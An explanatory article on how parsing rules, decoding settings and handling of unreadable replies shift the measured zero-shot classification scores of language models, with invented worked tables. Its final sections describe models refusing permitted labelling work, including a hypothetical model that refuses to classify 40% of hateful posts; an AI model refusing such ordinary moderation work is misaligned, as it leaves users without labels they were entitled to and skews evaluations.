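# How Output Parsing and Decoding Settings Change the Measured Zero-Shot Classification Scores of Large Language Models

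## How does a model's reply become a classification score?

Text classification assigns each text in a collection to one category from a fixed list. For example, an email might be classified as spam or not spam, and a customer's message as one of several dozen kinds of banking request. Traditionally, this required training a program on labelled examples. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it from instructions alone. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the prompt (the text given to the model) describes the task and lists the labels but contains no worked examples.

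Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, recommend zero-shot classification where labelled data are scarce or expensive, and where the label list changes so often that an ordinary classifier would need repeated retraining. They concede that a smaller model trained for the one task often still scores higher.

A language model returns text, but accuracy is calculated from labels. Evaluators therefore have to write code that converts the text into labels and choose how the model selects its words. These choices can raise or lower the published score even when the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

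### From a headline to a reply

AG News is a standard test collection for this task. It contains English news headlines with short descriptions, in the categories World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *ISBC* (2026), a paper on coding texts as short strings of bits, uses a copy with 127,600 items, divided equally among the categories. The test set makes up 7,600 of these items. One AG News item on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has the headline "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black" and a sentence reporting that short-sellers, traders who bet on falling prices, are doing well again. Its reference label, the answer that counts as correct, is Business.

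To have a model label that item, an evaluator might use a typical prompt like the one in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026). It asks the model to classify the article as World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology, adds "Respond with only the category name", gives the article, and ends with "Category:". The model continues from there.

A model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a label can take several of them. Cook and Song note that "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token in Google's Gemma 4 models, so the first token of the reply cannot separate these opposite answers. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that these probabilities can already serve as a classifier.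 Their prompt stops just before stating a sentence's sentiment, and they compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative".

For the Wall Street item, the probabilities of the first token might be 0.70 for "Business", 0.15 for "The", 0.05 for "World" and 0.10 for all other tokens combined (the figures are invented). A separate procedure, decoding, then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the reply starts with "Business". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in seven starts with "The" and becomes something like "The article belongs in Business", and one run in twenty starts with "World".

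Temperature controls how random that draw is. A low temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw becomes greedy decoding. The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Dwivedi and Soni used temperature 0 and a limit of 20 tokens.

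A reply that opens with "World" probably names the wrong topic, but one that opens with "The" may give the right topic later in the sentence, and the parsing code determines whether that counts as correct.

### Why a model answers in a sentence

Models write such sentences even when the prompt asks for one word, probably because of how developers train them. Pretraining on a huge body of text teaches a model only to predict what comes next. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, followed by preference alignment, which steers the model towards responses that people rated higher. Both steps make the model much more likely to answer the question, but neither involves a particular evaluator's list of four permitted strings. An opening phrase, a reason or some bold type may appeal to people using a chat assistant, but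 it is clutter for a program built to read a single word.

Cook and Song tested eleven open-weight models on five classification datasets and found replies with bullet points, markdown formatting or "Answer:" in front of the label. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that many instruction-tuned models answered with Arabic numerals even when the prompt asked for options by letter or Roman numeral. Accepting those numerals as well raised the number of models with more than 80% acceptable replies from 7 to 13 when the prompt contained no examples.

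How often this spoils a reply varies widely with both the model and the program that reads its replies. In Cook and Song's runs, the smallest Gemma 4 model failed to give a usable answer in 0.22% of cases and the largest in 0.01%. Dwivedi and Soni's first reading program found no label in 19.5% of the zero-shot replies of Llama 3.3 70B, a bigger model than any that Cook and Song tested, but their second program found a label in every reply.

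Learning to produce valid labels can account for most of an apparent gain in skill. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) instruction-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model with one training example per task. The share of its replies that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%, and its score on classification tasks it had not trained on rose from 12.78% to 43%. A program that picked a valid label at random scored 42.6%. The T5 model is tiny by present standards, and its result doesn't establish how much of current models' gains come from producing valid labels. But any model that starts to produce valid labels will score at least the guessing rate, whatever it has learned about the task.

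### The parser as a function

The parser is the rule that maps a reply to a label. Write Y for the label set {World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology} and ⊥ for "no label found". In Dwivedi and Soni's notation the parser is a function φ:

φ : all possible strings → Y ∪ {⊥}

A parser has to return a result for every reply a model could write, including replies its programmer did not anticipate. Two simple parsers are exact match and word search. Exact match accepts a reply only if it is identical to a label. Word search accepts a reply if it contains a label as a whole word, ignoring capitalization.

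| Reply | Exact match | Word search |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Business | Business |
| business. | ⊥ | Business |
| The article belongs in Business | ⊥ | Business |
| This is not a Business story | ⊥ | Business |
| Sci/Tech | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Finance | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Exact match rejects answers that any human reader would accept. Word search accepts them, but it also counts a category name that appears in a denial. Both reject "Sci/Tech", the dataset's usual name for its fourth category, because the evaluator's list spells it differently. Dwivedi and Soni have a similar mismatch. They mention "Sci/Tech" among the variants that their second parser handles, but the search pattern they print requires the full word "Science".

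The whole chain for one article x now fits on a line. Let π(x) be the prompt built around the article, M the model, and D the decoder, which uses the model's probabilities to produce a reply. The predicted label ŷ is

ŷ = φ( D( M, π(x) ) )

The evaluator compares ŷ with the reference label y, and a metric combines all the comparisons into one number. The model is one of four components that affect this number, and the evaluator chose the other three. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) adds a possible fifth, the computing environment. When Dwivedi and Soni replaced their first φ with their second, the zero-shot macro-F1 of Llama 3.3 70B (a summary score, defined below) rose from 0.796 to 0.907. This result comes from one model on 200 articles, but the increase is larger than the spread among the other strong zero-shot models in their comparison,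 which scored between 0.845 and 0.886.

### From labels to a score

Accuracy is the share of items on which the predicted label equals the reference label. It can be high even when a classifier misses every item in a rare class. *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a million tweets, of which 100 discuss a company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

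Other metrics therefore look at one class at a time. For a given class, the true positives (TP) are the items that belong to it and receive its label, the false positives (FP) receive the label without belonging, and the false negatives (FN) belong but receive some other label. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of items given a label that actually belong to that class. Recall is the share of items in the class that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a class with 50 items counts as much as one with 950.

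An invented example shows how these can differ. A news feed has 1,000 articles, 50 of them Business and 950 Other. The model replies once to each article, and 40 of its replies name both labels, such as "Other, though there is a Business angle". Half of those 40 articles are Business. Parser A labels all 40 replies Business, and parser B labels them all Other. The parsers agree on the remaining 960 replies.

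| | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| Business articles read as Business (TP) | 40 | 20 |
| Business articles read as Other (FN) | 10 | 30 |
| Other articles read as Business (FP) | 30 | 10 |
| Other articles read as Other | 920 | 940 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Precision for Business | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Recall for Business | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| F1 for Business | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.823 | 0.740 |

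The replies and the accuracy are the same, but Parser B halves recall for Business. It loses 20 correct Business labels and avoids 20 false ones, so accuracy doesn't change. Even without the avoided errors, the 20 lost labels would lower accuracy by only two points, because there are 1,000 articles, but they lower Business recall by forty points, because only 50 of those articles belong to that class. In general, an item from a class that makes up one twentieth of the data counts twenty times as much in that class's recall as in overall accuracy.

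Small samples make this worse. Dwivedi and Soni's 200 articles included 43 from the World category, so one misread World article shifts recall for that class by more than two percentage points.

The invented feed has no unreadable replies. Real ones do, and an evaluator has to choose what to divide by. A strict score runs over all test items and counts every ⊥ as an error. A valid-only score runs over just those items whose replies the parser could read. Coverage is the share of replies from which the parser reads a label, and for accuracy the three have a simple relation:

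strict accuracy = coverage × valid-only accuracy

If the parser reads 180 of 200 replies and 162 of those labels are correct, coverage is 90%, valid-only accuracy is 90% (162/180) and strict accuracy is 81% (162/200). A reader who has only one of the accuracy figures needs the coverage to calculate the other. Cook and Song count unreadable replies as wrong. Dwivedi and Soni also compute valid-only accuracy but use it only for diagnosis, because parse failures may be more common in some classes than in others.

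Macro-F1 also depends on how an unreadable reply is counted as an error. Such a reply to a Business article is clearly a false negative for Business, but scoring rules differ on whether it is also a false positive for another class. Cook and Song assign each unreadable reply to one of the wrong classes, spreading the replies as evenly as they can. Dwivedi and Soni describe a rule that counts the reply as both a false positive and a false negative for every class. They call this equivalent to a random wrong answer, but as written it lowers the score more than a random wrong answer would. Two strict macro-F1 scores can therefore differ even when the replies and the parser are the same.

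### Where a setting can act

An evaluator can change what the prompt asks the model to write, how the decoder chooses tokens, and how the parser reads the finished text. Only the first two change the reply itself.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which include many multiple-choice questions. They treated each score as the output of nested steps: dataset, prompt, generation, extraction and scoring, and aggregation. Their method separates changes to the parser, which they tested by re-scoring stored replies, from changes to the prompt or decoding settings, which required generating new ones.

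The benchmark RedSage-Bench stops generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes reasoning before it answers, and its first line break comes in that reasoning, so the evaluator received empty replies. Berriche and colleagues let the model run to its end marker, gave it enough tokens to finish reasoning, and stripped the reasoning before extracting the answer. The score rose by 85.9 percentage points. No parser could have produced that gain from the stored replies, because they contained no answers.

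Decoding settings can also raise the score of a model that can classify the text but often fails to reply with a valid label. Kung and Peng tested T0, an early instruction-tuned model that gave a valid label only about 65% of the time. When they blocked every token that would have led outside the label set, its classification score rose from 34.0 to 51.3. T0 went from trailing another model, TK-Instruct, by ten points to leading it by four when both were restricted this way.

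Parser effects are the easiest to check. An evaluator who has kept the raw replies can run different parsers on them without calling the model again, so any difference in the score is due to the parser. Testing a new prompt or temperature requires new replies, and if the decoder samples at random, part of any difference in the score is due to chance.

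## Which label counts when a reply names several?

A word search can find the label in "The article belongs in Business", which contains only one. Many replies contain two or more, and the parser then needs a rule for choosing between them. The usual rules pick different labels from these replies, and the choice of rule can shift recall by tens of points. In hate-speech detection, for example, a program labels each post "hate" or "neutral". Hateful posts are rare, and the word "hate" appears in almost any discussion of whether a post is hateful.

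### How two labels get into one reply

Some texts fit two categories. *SIGHT* (2023), which presents a dataset of student comments from higher education, describes an early attempt to have a model choose the best of nine categories for each comment. This was difficult because a comment could belong to several. The human annotators had rules for which category took priority. A model without such rules may hedge by naming two labels, as in "Hate, though some readers would call it neutral."

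Other replies repeat the options before answering. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) describes a parser that can first remove the original prompt from the response, so that it doesn't extract a letter from the question or the answer choices. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, similarly check that the answer extracted from an arithmetic reply isn't just copied from the input.

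Reasoning adds more label mentions to a reply. A model that discusses whether a post is hateful will probably write "hate" whatever it concludes, and some prompts ask for such a discussion. *xList-Hate* (2026), for example, splits hate-speech detection into yes-or-no questions and asks for a short justification followed by the answer inside a tag. A model can also switch to a different label partway through its reply and leave the first one in the text.

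Negation can also mislead a parser. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) sorted model replies into "hate" and "non-hate". Where models added explanations, the researchers read the different replies by hand and used keywords such as "hateful" and "not hateful" to label them. A program that searches for "hateful" would find it in both phrases, which a human reader can easily tell apart.

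### What each rule misreads

The table below shows the results of applying five rules to six invented replies. "First" and "last" take the label that appears first or last in the text. "Hate listed first" looks for "hate" anywhere in the reply and checks for "neutral" only if it finds none, so with two labels, any reply that mentions "hate" counts as hate. "Marker" takes the label directly after "Answer:", and "conflict" rejects every reply that names both labels. As before, ⊥ means the parser returns no label.

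| Reply | Meaning | First | Last | Hate listed first | Marker | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, though some readers would call it neutral. | hate | hate | neutral | hate | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Neutral. Nothing here amounts to hate. | neutral | neutral | hate | hate | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Hate or neutral? The post only quotes the slur. Neutral. | neutral | hate | neutral | hate | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| The opening is neutral, but the ending is a threat. Answer: hate | hate | neutral | hate | hate | hate | ⊥ |
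| Answer: neutral. On reflection, the slur makes this hate. | hate | neutral | hate | hate | neutral | ⊥ |
| This is not hate. | neutral | hate | hate | hate | ⊥ | hate |

The first-label rule works when the model answers and then explains, but fails when the model repeats the options, deliberates or corrects itself. The last-label rule works in all three of those cases, but fails when the model follows its answer with a qualification or a remark about the label it rejected.

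A marker phrase before the final answer avoids most of this ambiguity, if the model writes it. The prompt for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, asks for the phrase "answer is", and *ABCD* (2026) looks for the last occurrence of it in each reply. This pattern worked on over 95% of replies for most models, but on only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces.

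If a reply contains two markers, the evaluator still has to choose which one to count. The strict parser in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, takes the first answer tag. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on audio, takes the last. If a model tagged B and then corrected itself to C, the first parser would record B and the second would record C.

The conflict rule never picks the wrong label from a reply that names both, but it still classifies "This is not hate" as hate because that reply names only one label. All the other rules in the table also fail on this reply, although the marker rule returns no label instead of the wrong one. A programmer can add a pattern that treats "not hate" as a denial, but a looser pattern that allows a word between "not" and "hate" will also match "This is not just hate, it is a threat", which does apply the hate label.

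A parser can also count mentions. When the parser in *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* finds no explicit statement of the answer, it counts every standalone option letter and picks the most frequent. It marks ties as ambiguous for a person to check. If a reply mentions B several times while ruling it out and then names C once, this method would select B.

Single-letter labels can be misread because A and I are also English words. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, A to J, and *ABCD* reports that one fallback in the benchmark's evaluation code takes the last standalone letter in that range. If a reply reaches that fallback and ends with "that is the option I would choose", the code reads the pronoun as option I.

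### The order of the program's own list

A programmer who wants the first label in the text can easily write code that does something else. The first parser that Dwivedi and Soni print for AG News has this form:

```
for label in labels:
    if label.lower() in reply.lower():
        return label
```

The loop takes the first label on the programmer's list, say World, and checks whether it occurs anywhere in the reply. If it doesn't, the loop checks for Sports, and then for Business. A label's position in the reply doesn't affect the result, so "Business, because it reports on world trade" is counted as World. "Business: a worldwide recall of cars" is also counted as World, because the code accepts a label inside a longer word.

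Their second parser searches the reply from left to right for all four labels at once, matching only whole words, and returns the first label it finds. It classifies both replies above as Business. It still classifies "A story about the world economy, so Business" as World, because the search ignores capitalization and matches the ordinary noun "world" as if it were the label.

"First match" in a methods section can therefore mean either of two rules. *Beyond Accuracy* uses a parser that finds the last answer tag, compares the text after it with the list of answer choices, and returns the earliest choice in the list that matches.

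### Labels inside other labels

The loop causes the most errors when one label contains another. SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences, has five sentiment classes, including "positive" and "very positive". If "positive" comes earlier in the list, the loop returns it for every reply of "very positive". Recall for "very positive" is then zero, however well the model classifies, and precision for "positive" falls.

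Cook and Song, who chose most of their datasets because the labels overlap in this way, search for the longest label first. Matching only whole words would avoid finding "accurate" inside "inaccurate" or "hate" inside "hateful", but it would still find "positive" in "very positive".

A left-to-right search matches "very positive" rather than "positive" in any list order, because the longer label starts earlier in the text. It can still return the wrong label when two labels start at the same point, as the customer-request labels "refund" and "refund delayed" would. Python's standard pattern search then takes whichever label the programmer wrote first, so the longer one has to come first.

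Longest-first matching favours long label names if the program searches the whole reply for one label at a time, because it is then another list-order rule, with the list sorted by length. Such a program would classify the reply "Positive, but not very positive" as "very positive". On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with the labels SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO, it would assign NOT ENOUGH INFO to any reply that contains that label.

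The same evaluators may also treat conflicting labels differently depending on the answer format. Cook and Song ran some tests in JSON, a data format that encloses the answer in braces. The parser for these tests reads everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, so two separate JSON objects cause an error. A model that answers and then corrects itself is therefore marked wrong, even if both objects contain the same correct label, whereas in plain text its reply would usually be assigned some label.

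### One hundred posts

An invented test set shows how much the rule can matter. Of 100 posts, 20 are hateful and 80 are neutral. The model has replied once to each:

| | Only "hate" | Only "neutral" | Both, "hate" first | Both, "neutral" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hateful posts | 12 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 80 neutral posts | 4 | 60 | 12 | 4 |

The rules agree on the 78 replies that name one label and differ on the 22 that name both. Under the first-label rule, the program finds 12 + 5 = 17 of the 20 hateful posts, a recall of 85%. It also labels 4 + 12 = 16 neutral posts as hate, so 17 of the 33 posts it flags are hateful, a precision of 52%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

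| Rule | Hateful posts found | Neutral posts labelled hate | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First label in the text | 17 | 16 | 85% | 52% | 81% |
| Last label in the text | 13 | 8 | 65% | 62% | 85% |
| Conflict counts as wrong | 12 | 4 | 60% | 75% | 72% |
| Any mention of hate | 18 | 20 | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Loop with "neutral" listed first | 12 | 4 | 60% | 75% | 88% |

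Recall ranges from 60% to 90% on the same replies, depending on the rule. F1 for the hate class varies only from 0.62 to 0.67, because precision falls as recall rises. Accuracy ranks the rules in yet another order. The highest accuracy, 88%, comes from a loop that happens to list "neutral" first. Swapping the two entries turns that loop into the any-mention rule and lowers accuracy by ten points. A program that labelled every post neutral would be 80% accurate.

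The first-label rule has 20 points more recall than the last-label rule, but this doesn't mean that it extracts better judgements from the replies. "Hate" comes first in 17 of the 22 mixed replies (77%), and about as often when the post is neutral (12 of 16) as when it is hateful (5 of 6), so the order of the labels is only weakly related to whether the post is hateful. Choosing "hate" at random 77% of the time would, on average, assign that label to 4.6 of the 6 hateful posts and 12.4 of the 16 neutral ones, almost the same as the first-label rule's 5 and 12.

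The first-label rule mostly picks up the model's habit of mentioning hate first. Suppose a new prompt swaps the order of the labels in all 22 mixed replies but leaves the conclusions unchanged. Under this rule, recall falls from 85% to 65%, while precision rises from 52% to 62% and accuracy from 81% to 85%. A developer who made the opposite change and looked only at recall would see a gain of 20 points. In general, the rule raises recall for whichever class the model tends to name first and usually lowers precision for that class somewhat.

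A user may still want high recall. A moderation team that reads every flagged post might accept the any-mention rule, which misses two hateful posts and flags 38 posts for the team to read. But choosing that rule would be much like choosing a threshold for any other classifier, and the team could not fairly compare the resulting recall with another model's recall under a different rule.

### When the first label deserves trust

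Some evidence suggests that the order of labels is more informative in real replies than in the invented ones. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) studied tasks in which a text can have several correct labels and the model lists all that apply. The first label was right more often than the second. The paper attributes this to models writing the most likely label first, with high confidence, and considering a less likely one only after finishing the first.

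This supports the first-label rule for a model that answers directly and then adds a second candidate. It provides little support for the rule when a model discusses the options before deciding, because the first label it mentions may not be its answer.

A model's bias towards certain labels may also affect which one it names first. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification*, found that LLaMA-2-70B-Chat favoured the labels "movies" and "convert" on one dataset, whatever the correct label was. Moving the correct option around the list changed the performance of some open models by more than 50%, but that of GPT-3.5 Turbo by less than 10%. These models are old, and the experiments measured which label a model chose, not which it mentioned first. But if a model also tends to name the label it favours early in its replies, a first-label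 parser will add to the bias.

The safest choice is a parsing rule that fits the prompt. *Harnessing the Power of Multiple Minds* (2024) told models to put the final answer at the end, so its parser took the last option mentioned. *SCOPEBENCH*, by Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can tell universal norms from culture-specific ones. They had models fill in a "Label:" field before giving one to three sentences of reasoning, and their parser reads the word after "Label:".

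Elsewhere in the benchmark, Liang and colleagues use first-match rules. For multiple-choice questions, the parser takes the first standalone letter from A to F. For replies graded by a second model, it takes the first occurrence of "Appropriate", "Evasive" or "Harmful" in the grader's output. Both prompts require a single letter or word, so competing labels should be rare. The fallback for a missing "Label:" field is weaker because it searches the entire reply for keywords. A reply explaining that a value is universal but the custom is specific to one country contains both keywords, and the stated rule doesn't specify which one counts.

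*TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the conflict rule. It asked models whether questions were clear or ill-posed (ambiguous, contradictory or missing information). One version of the task has nine labels, including "none", "what", "when" and "where". Searching an explanation for those words would not work, because almost any English paragraph contains some of them.

The parser in *TIPS* accepts only an explicit decision in the expected format and never infers a label from the explanation. A reply with conflicting decisions is invalid and counts as an error. The parser is "label-blind", meaning it has no access to the correct answer, so it cannot resolve a conflict in the model's favour. Jiang and colleagues report the share of valid replies separately, so readers can see how much of a low score might come from this strictness.

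Accuracy depends on how a benchmark treats rejected replies, as well as on which replies it rejects. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, skips any question for which its parser finds no unambiguous answer. Skipping the 22 mixed replies in the invented example would raise the conflict rule's accuracy from 72% to 92%.

Several recent parsers apply rules in order of priority. *SEPAL* (2026) removes the model's separate reasoning block, looks for final-answer markers near the end, and takes the last match within the best group of patterns. Its test suite includes explanations that contain "yes" or "no" without declaring an answer. *RFEval* (2026) also removes the reasoning, then looks for an explicit answer tag. If that fails, it takes the candidate that ends latest in the text, to capture the model's conclusion. On multiple-choice tests, *EffGen* (2026) looks at the final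 answer and takes the first letter if there are several. Each choice is reasonable, but the three parsers would sometimes score the same reply differently.

### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to have scored the same classification replies under the first-label, last-label and conflict rules, so it is unknown how much the choice of rule changes scores on real data. The effect depends on how many replies name several labels, which papers seldom report. If a model almost always answers with just one label, the three rules give nearly the same score.

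The closest comparison comes from mathematics. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied two scoring rules to the same Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 school-level word problems. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. The difference comes only from the choice of rule, but it may not be the same in classification, because a worked solution contains many numbers and a classification reply may contain only one label.

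Dwivedi and Soni's second parser improved on their first mostly by finding labels where the first had found none, so comparing the two is not a direct test of list order against text order. They also give an example of a reply that the first parser could not read, a long sentence ending in "World", but the loop as printed would find that word. The code they ran may have differed from the code in the paper.

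Another of Dwivedi and Soni's results could depend on the first-label rule. When they added one to three worked examples to the prompt, so that the task was no longer zero-shot, the macro-F1 of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.907 to between 0.635 and 0.757. The second parser still found a label in every reply, and they conclude that the model really did classify worse. They also suggest that the examples led it to write longer, more deliberative answers. If some of those answers mentioned World before giving Business as the final answer, the parser would have returned the wrong label without recording a parse failure. Rescoring the stored replies by the last label would test this, except where the 20-token limit cut a reply off before its conclusion.

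## What happens to replies from which no label can be read?

Rules for choosing between labels don't work when a reply contains no label, or only one that isn't on the evaluator's list. The parser then returns ⊥, and the evaluator has to decide how to score it. That decision can change recall for a rare class by tens of points on the same replies.

### Why a reply has no readable label

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate texts on five-step scales of offensiveness and politeness. Their code could not read 22 of GPT-4o's replies. In 14 cases, the text was in Polish and the model gave its label in Polish, although the prompt listed the labels in English. In the other eight, the text was very short or was itself a question, and GPT-4o asked for more input instead of rating it. Claude failed three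 times, each on a text that named famous actors, which triggered its copyright safeguards.

These failures need different remedies. A Polish label is a complete answer, and a translation table with five entries would recover it. Requests for more input and refusals contain no rating. Because something in the text usually triggers a refusal, refusals can be much more common in one class than in another.

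Models also sometimes return labels that aren't among the options, such as "Finance" for a news article, which is a sensible description but not one of the four AG News categories. On a multiple-choice test, a model may give a letter beyond the last option or rank all the options instead of picking one. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the answers to multiple-choice questions. They told it to return "NONE" for rankings such as "C, D, A, B", refusals and requests for clarification.

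Empty replies and replies cut off by a token limit often result from the evaluator's own settings. A limit of 20 tokens, as in Dwivedi and Soni's tests, is enough for a category name but not for an explanation followed by one. The early stop in RedSage-Bench produced empty replies from a model that was able to answer. Most model providers report whether a reply ended normally or hit the limit, so an evaluator can count the replies that hit it and rerun them with a higher limit before deciding how to score the rest.

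### Five conventions

The simplest convention is to count an unreadable reply as wrong, which gives the strict score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) does this for BenchHub, a collection that pools 54 existing benchmarks. It tests 15 open-weight models in English and Korean, with instructions to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that a program can easily find. Under this convention, accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of replies with a readable answer. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave no readable answer in 13.33% of its English replies, so it could not have scored above 86.67% in English.

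Wang and colleagues exclude unreadable replies instead. They sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models through the API (the connection programmers use) and through the chatbot websites, to see whether benchmark scores carry over. Excluding replies can have changed their averages only slightly, because 101,977 of 102,048 replies received a score. The lowest share of replies scored for any model and benchmark was 98.0%, for GPT-5.3 Instant's website replies on BBQ, a test of social bias.

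Wang and colleagues' coverage figure may overlook one kind of missing answer. AA-Omniscience, one of their nine benchmarks, consists of factual questions with free-text answers. It isn't a classification task, but it raises the same problem of how to count replies that give no answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and Wang and colleagues leave unattempted questions out of the accuracy calculation. Yet they list 100% coverage for every model on this benchmark. Either the models almost never declined a question, or the coverage figure counts declined questions as readable answers.

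A third convention is to fill in a default label. Schäfer and colleagues gave all 25 failures the lowest rating, "not offensive" or "not polite". They were comparing several prompts on the same texts, and dropping a reply would have left some texts with ratings from fewer prompts than others. The study had more than 15,000 human ratings, so 25 replies can hardly have changed the results. In a study with more failures, the choice of default could matter. Schäfer and colleagues measured how far the model's rating was from a human's on a scale of 1 to 5, so a default at the end of the scale can be off by four points, but one in the middle by only two.

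Assigning the most common class to unreadable replies can make a useless model look accurate. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) includes a baseline that gives every text the majority label. In one of its datasets, which covers nationalist parties' positions on European integration as reported in newspapers, 83% of the texts belong to the largest of three classes. The baseline was therefore 83% accurate, while GPT-4, now an old model, was 38% accurate. If GPT-4 had refused every text and the evaluator's code had filled in the majority label, its accuracy would have more than doubled, but its macro-F1 would have risen only from 0.26 to 0.30.

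The fourth convention draws a label at random, as *ABCD* does for multiple-choice questions when it finds no answer. (*ABCD*'s prompts contain worked examples, so they are not zero-shot.) With k labels, the draw is right one time in k on average. Dwivedi and Soni's first parser found no label in 39 of 200 replies from Llama 3.3 70B. Random draws among the four categories would have added about ten correct answers, or five percentage points. The score would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so two evaluators could report different scores for the same replies using the same code.

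The fifth convention is to ask again until the model gives a valid label. Wang and colleagues retried only for technical problems. If a chatbot website had not finished a reply after 600 seconds, their program opened a new conversation and sent the prompt again. It kept refusals as they were.

### Parsers that never give up

Coverage near 100% can mean that the model always answered or that the parser always returns a label. On MMLU-Pro, *ABCD* had to pick an option at random only once, across 13 models and every ordering of the options that it tested. But before picking at random, its method uses a small language model to find the option closest in meaning to the last sentence of the reply. This step always returns an option, even for "I cannot help with this question." It handled 17% of the replies from one DeepSeek model and 10% of those from another. *ABCD* doesn't report how many of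 those last sentences contained an answer.

Simple text patterns can have the same fault. One pattern that Wang and colleagues list for BBQ accepts an option letter at the start of a line, so as printed it would read "Both people could be responsible" as option B. The first author checked 1,280 replies by hand and found 17 in which the program had missed or misread an answer. On the multiple-choice tests, however, the check covered only replies that the program had scored as wrong or unreadable, so it would probably not reveal a misreading that happened to give the right letter.

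An evaluator can test for this by feeding the parser a few dozen refusals and clarifying questions. The parser should return ⊥ for all of them.

### How far can a convention move the score?

None of the five conventions changes the labels that the parser did read, which limits their effect on accuracy. Let c be the coverage and a the valid-only accuracy. The readable replies contribute ca to overall accuracy. The unreadable ones make up 1 − c of the items, and whatever labels they receive, the share of them that is correct lies between none and all. Therefore:

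ca ≤ accuracy after any repair ≤ ca + (1 − c)

In the earlier example, coverage (c) and valid-only accuracy (a) are both 90%, so accuracy after any repair is between 81% and 91%. Counting failures as wrong gives the lower bound. Assigning random labels to the failures gives an average accuracy of ca + (1 − c)/k with k classes, which is 86% with two classes and 82% with ten.

Valid-only accuracy, a, always falls within the same range because it equals ca + (1 − c)a. Excluding the unreadable replies therefore gives the same accuracy as assuming that the model would have been right on them as often as on the others. That assumption is reasonable if the failures came from a dropped internet connection, but much less so if the model refused certain texts because of their content.

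The range is 1 − c wide, so coverage alone is enough to tell whether the convention could matter. The range is 0.07 percentage points wide for Wang and colleagues' full set of replies, and 98 points wide for Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies under BenchHub's original parser. In the Gemma case, the score barely measures the model's knowledge.

The same bounds apply to the recall of a single class when they are calculated from that class's coverage and valid-only recall. An evaluator who has the reference labels can calculate both values. Coverage for a single class can be far lower than coverage for the whole test.

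### A model that refuses hateful posts

In an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful and 900 are neutral. The model refuses to process 40 of the hateful posts, perhaps because they contain slurs, and labels 54 of the other 60 correctly. It refuses none of the neutral posts, labels 855 of them correctly and wrongly labels the other 45 as hateful.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Hateful posts found | Hate recall | Hate precision | Accuracy |
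|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 54 of 60 | 90% | 55% | 94.7% |
| Count as wrong | 54 of 100 | 54% | 55% | 90.9% |
| Default to neutral | 54 of 100 | 54% | 55% | 90.9% |
| Random label (on average) | 74 of 100 | 74% | 62% | 92.9% |
| Default to hateful | 94 of 100 | 94% | 68% | 94.9% |

Accuracy varies by four points and recall by forty, because the model refuses to label only 4% of all posts but 40% of the hateful ones. Reporting only the overall coverage of 96% would make the problem look minor and hide the 60% coverage for the hateful class.

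Every refused post is hateful, so labeling refusals as neutral gives the same figures as counting them as wrong. A paper that reports it "assigned the neutral label to a small number of refusals" may therefore have applied the harshest available convention to the hateful class, which readers care about most.

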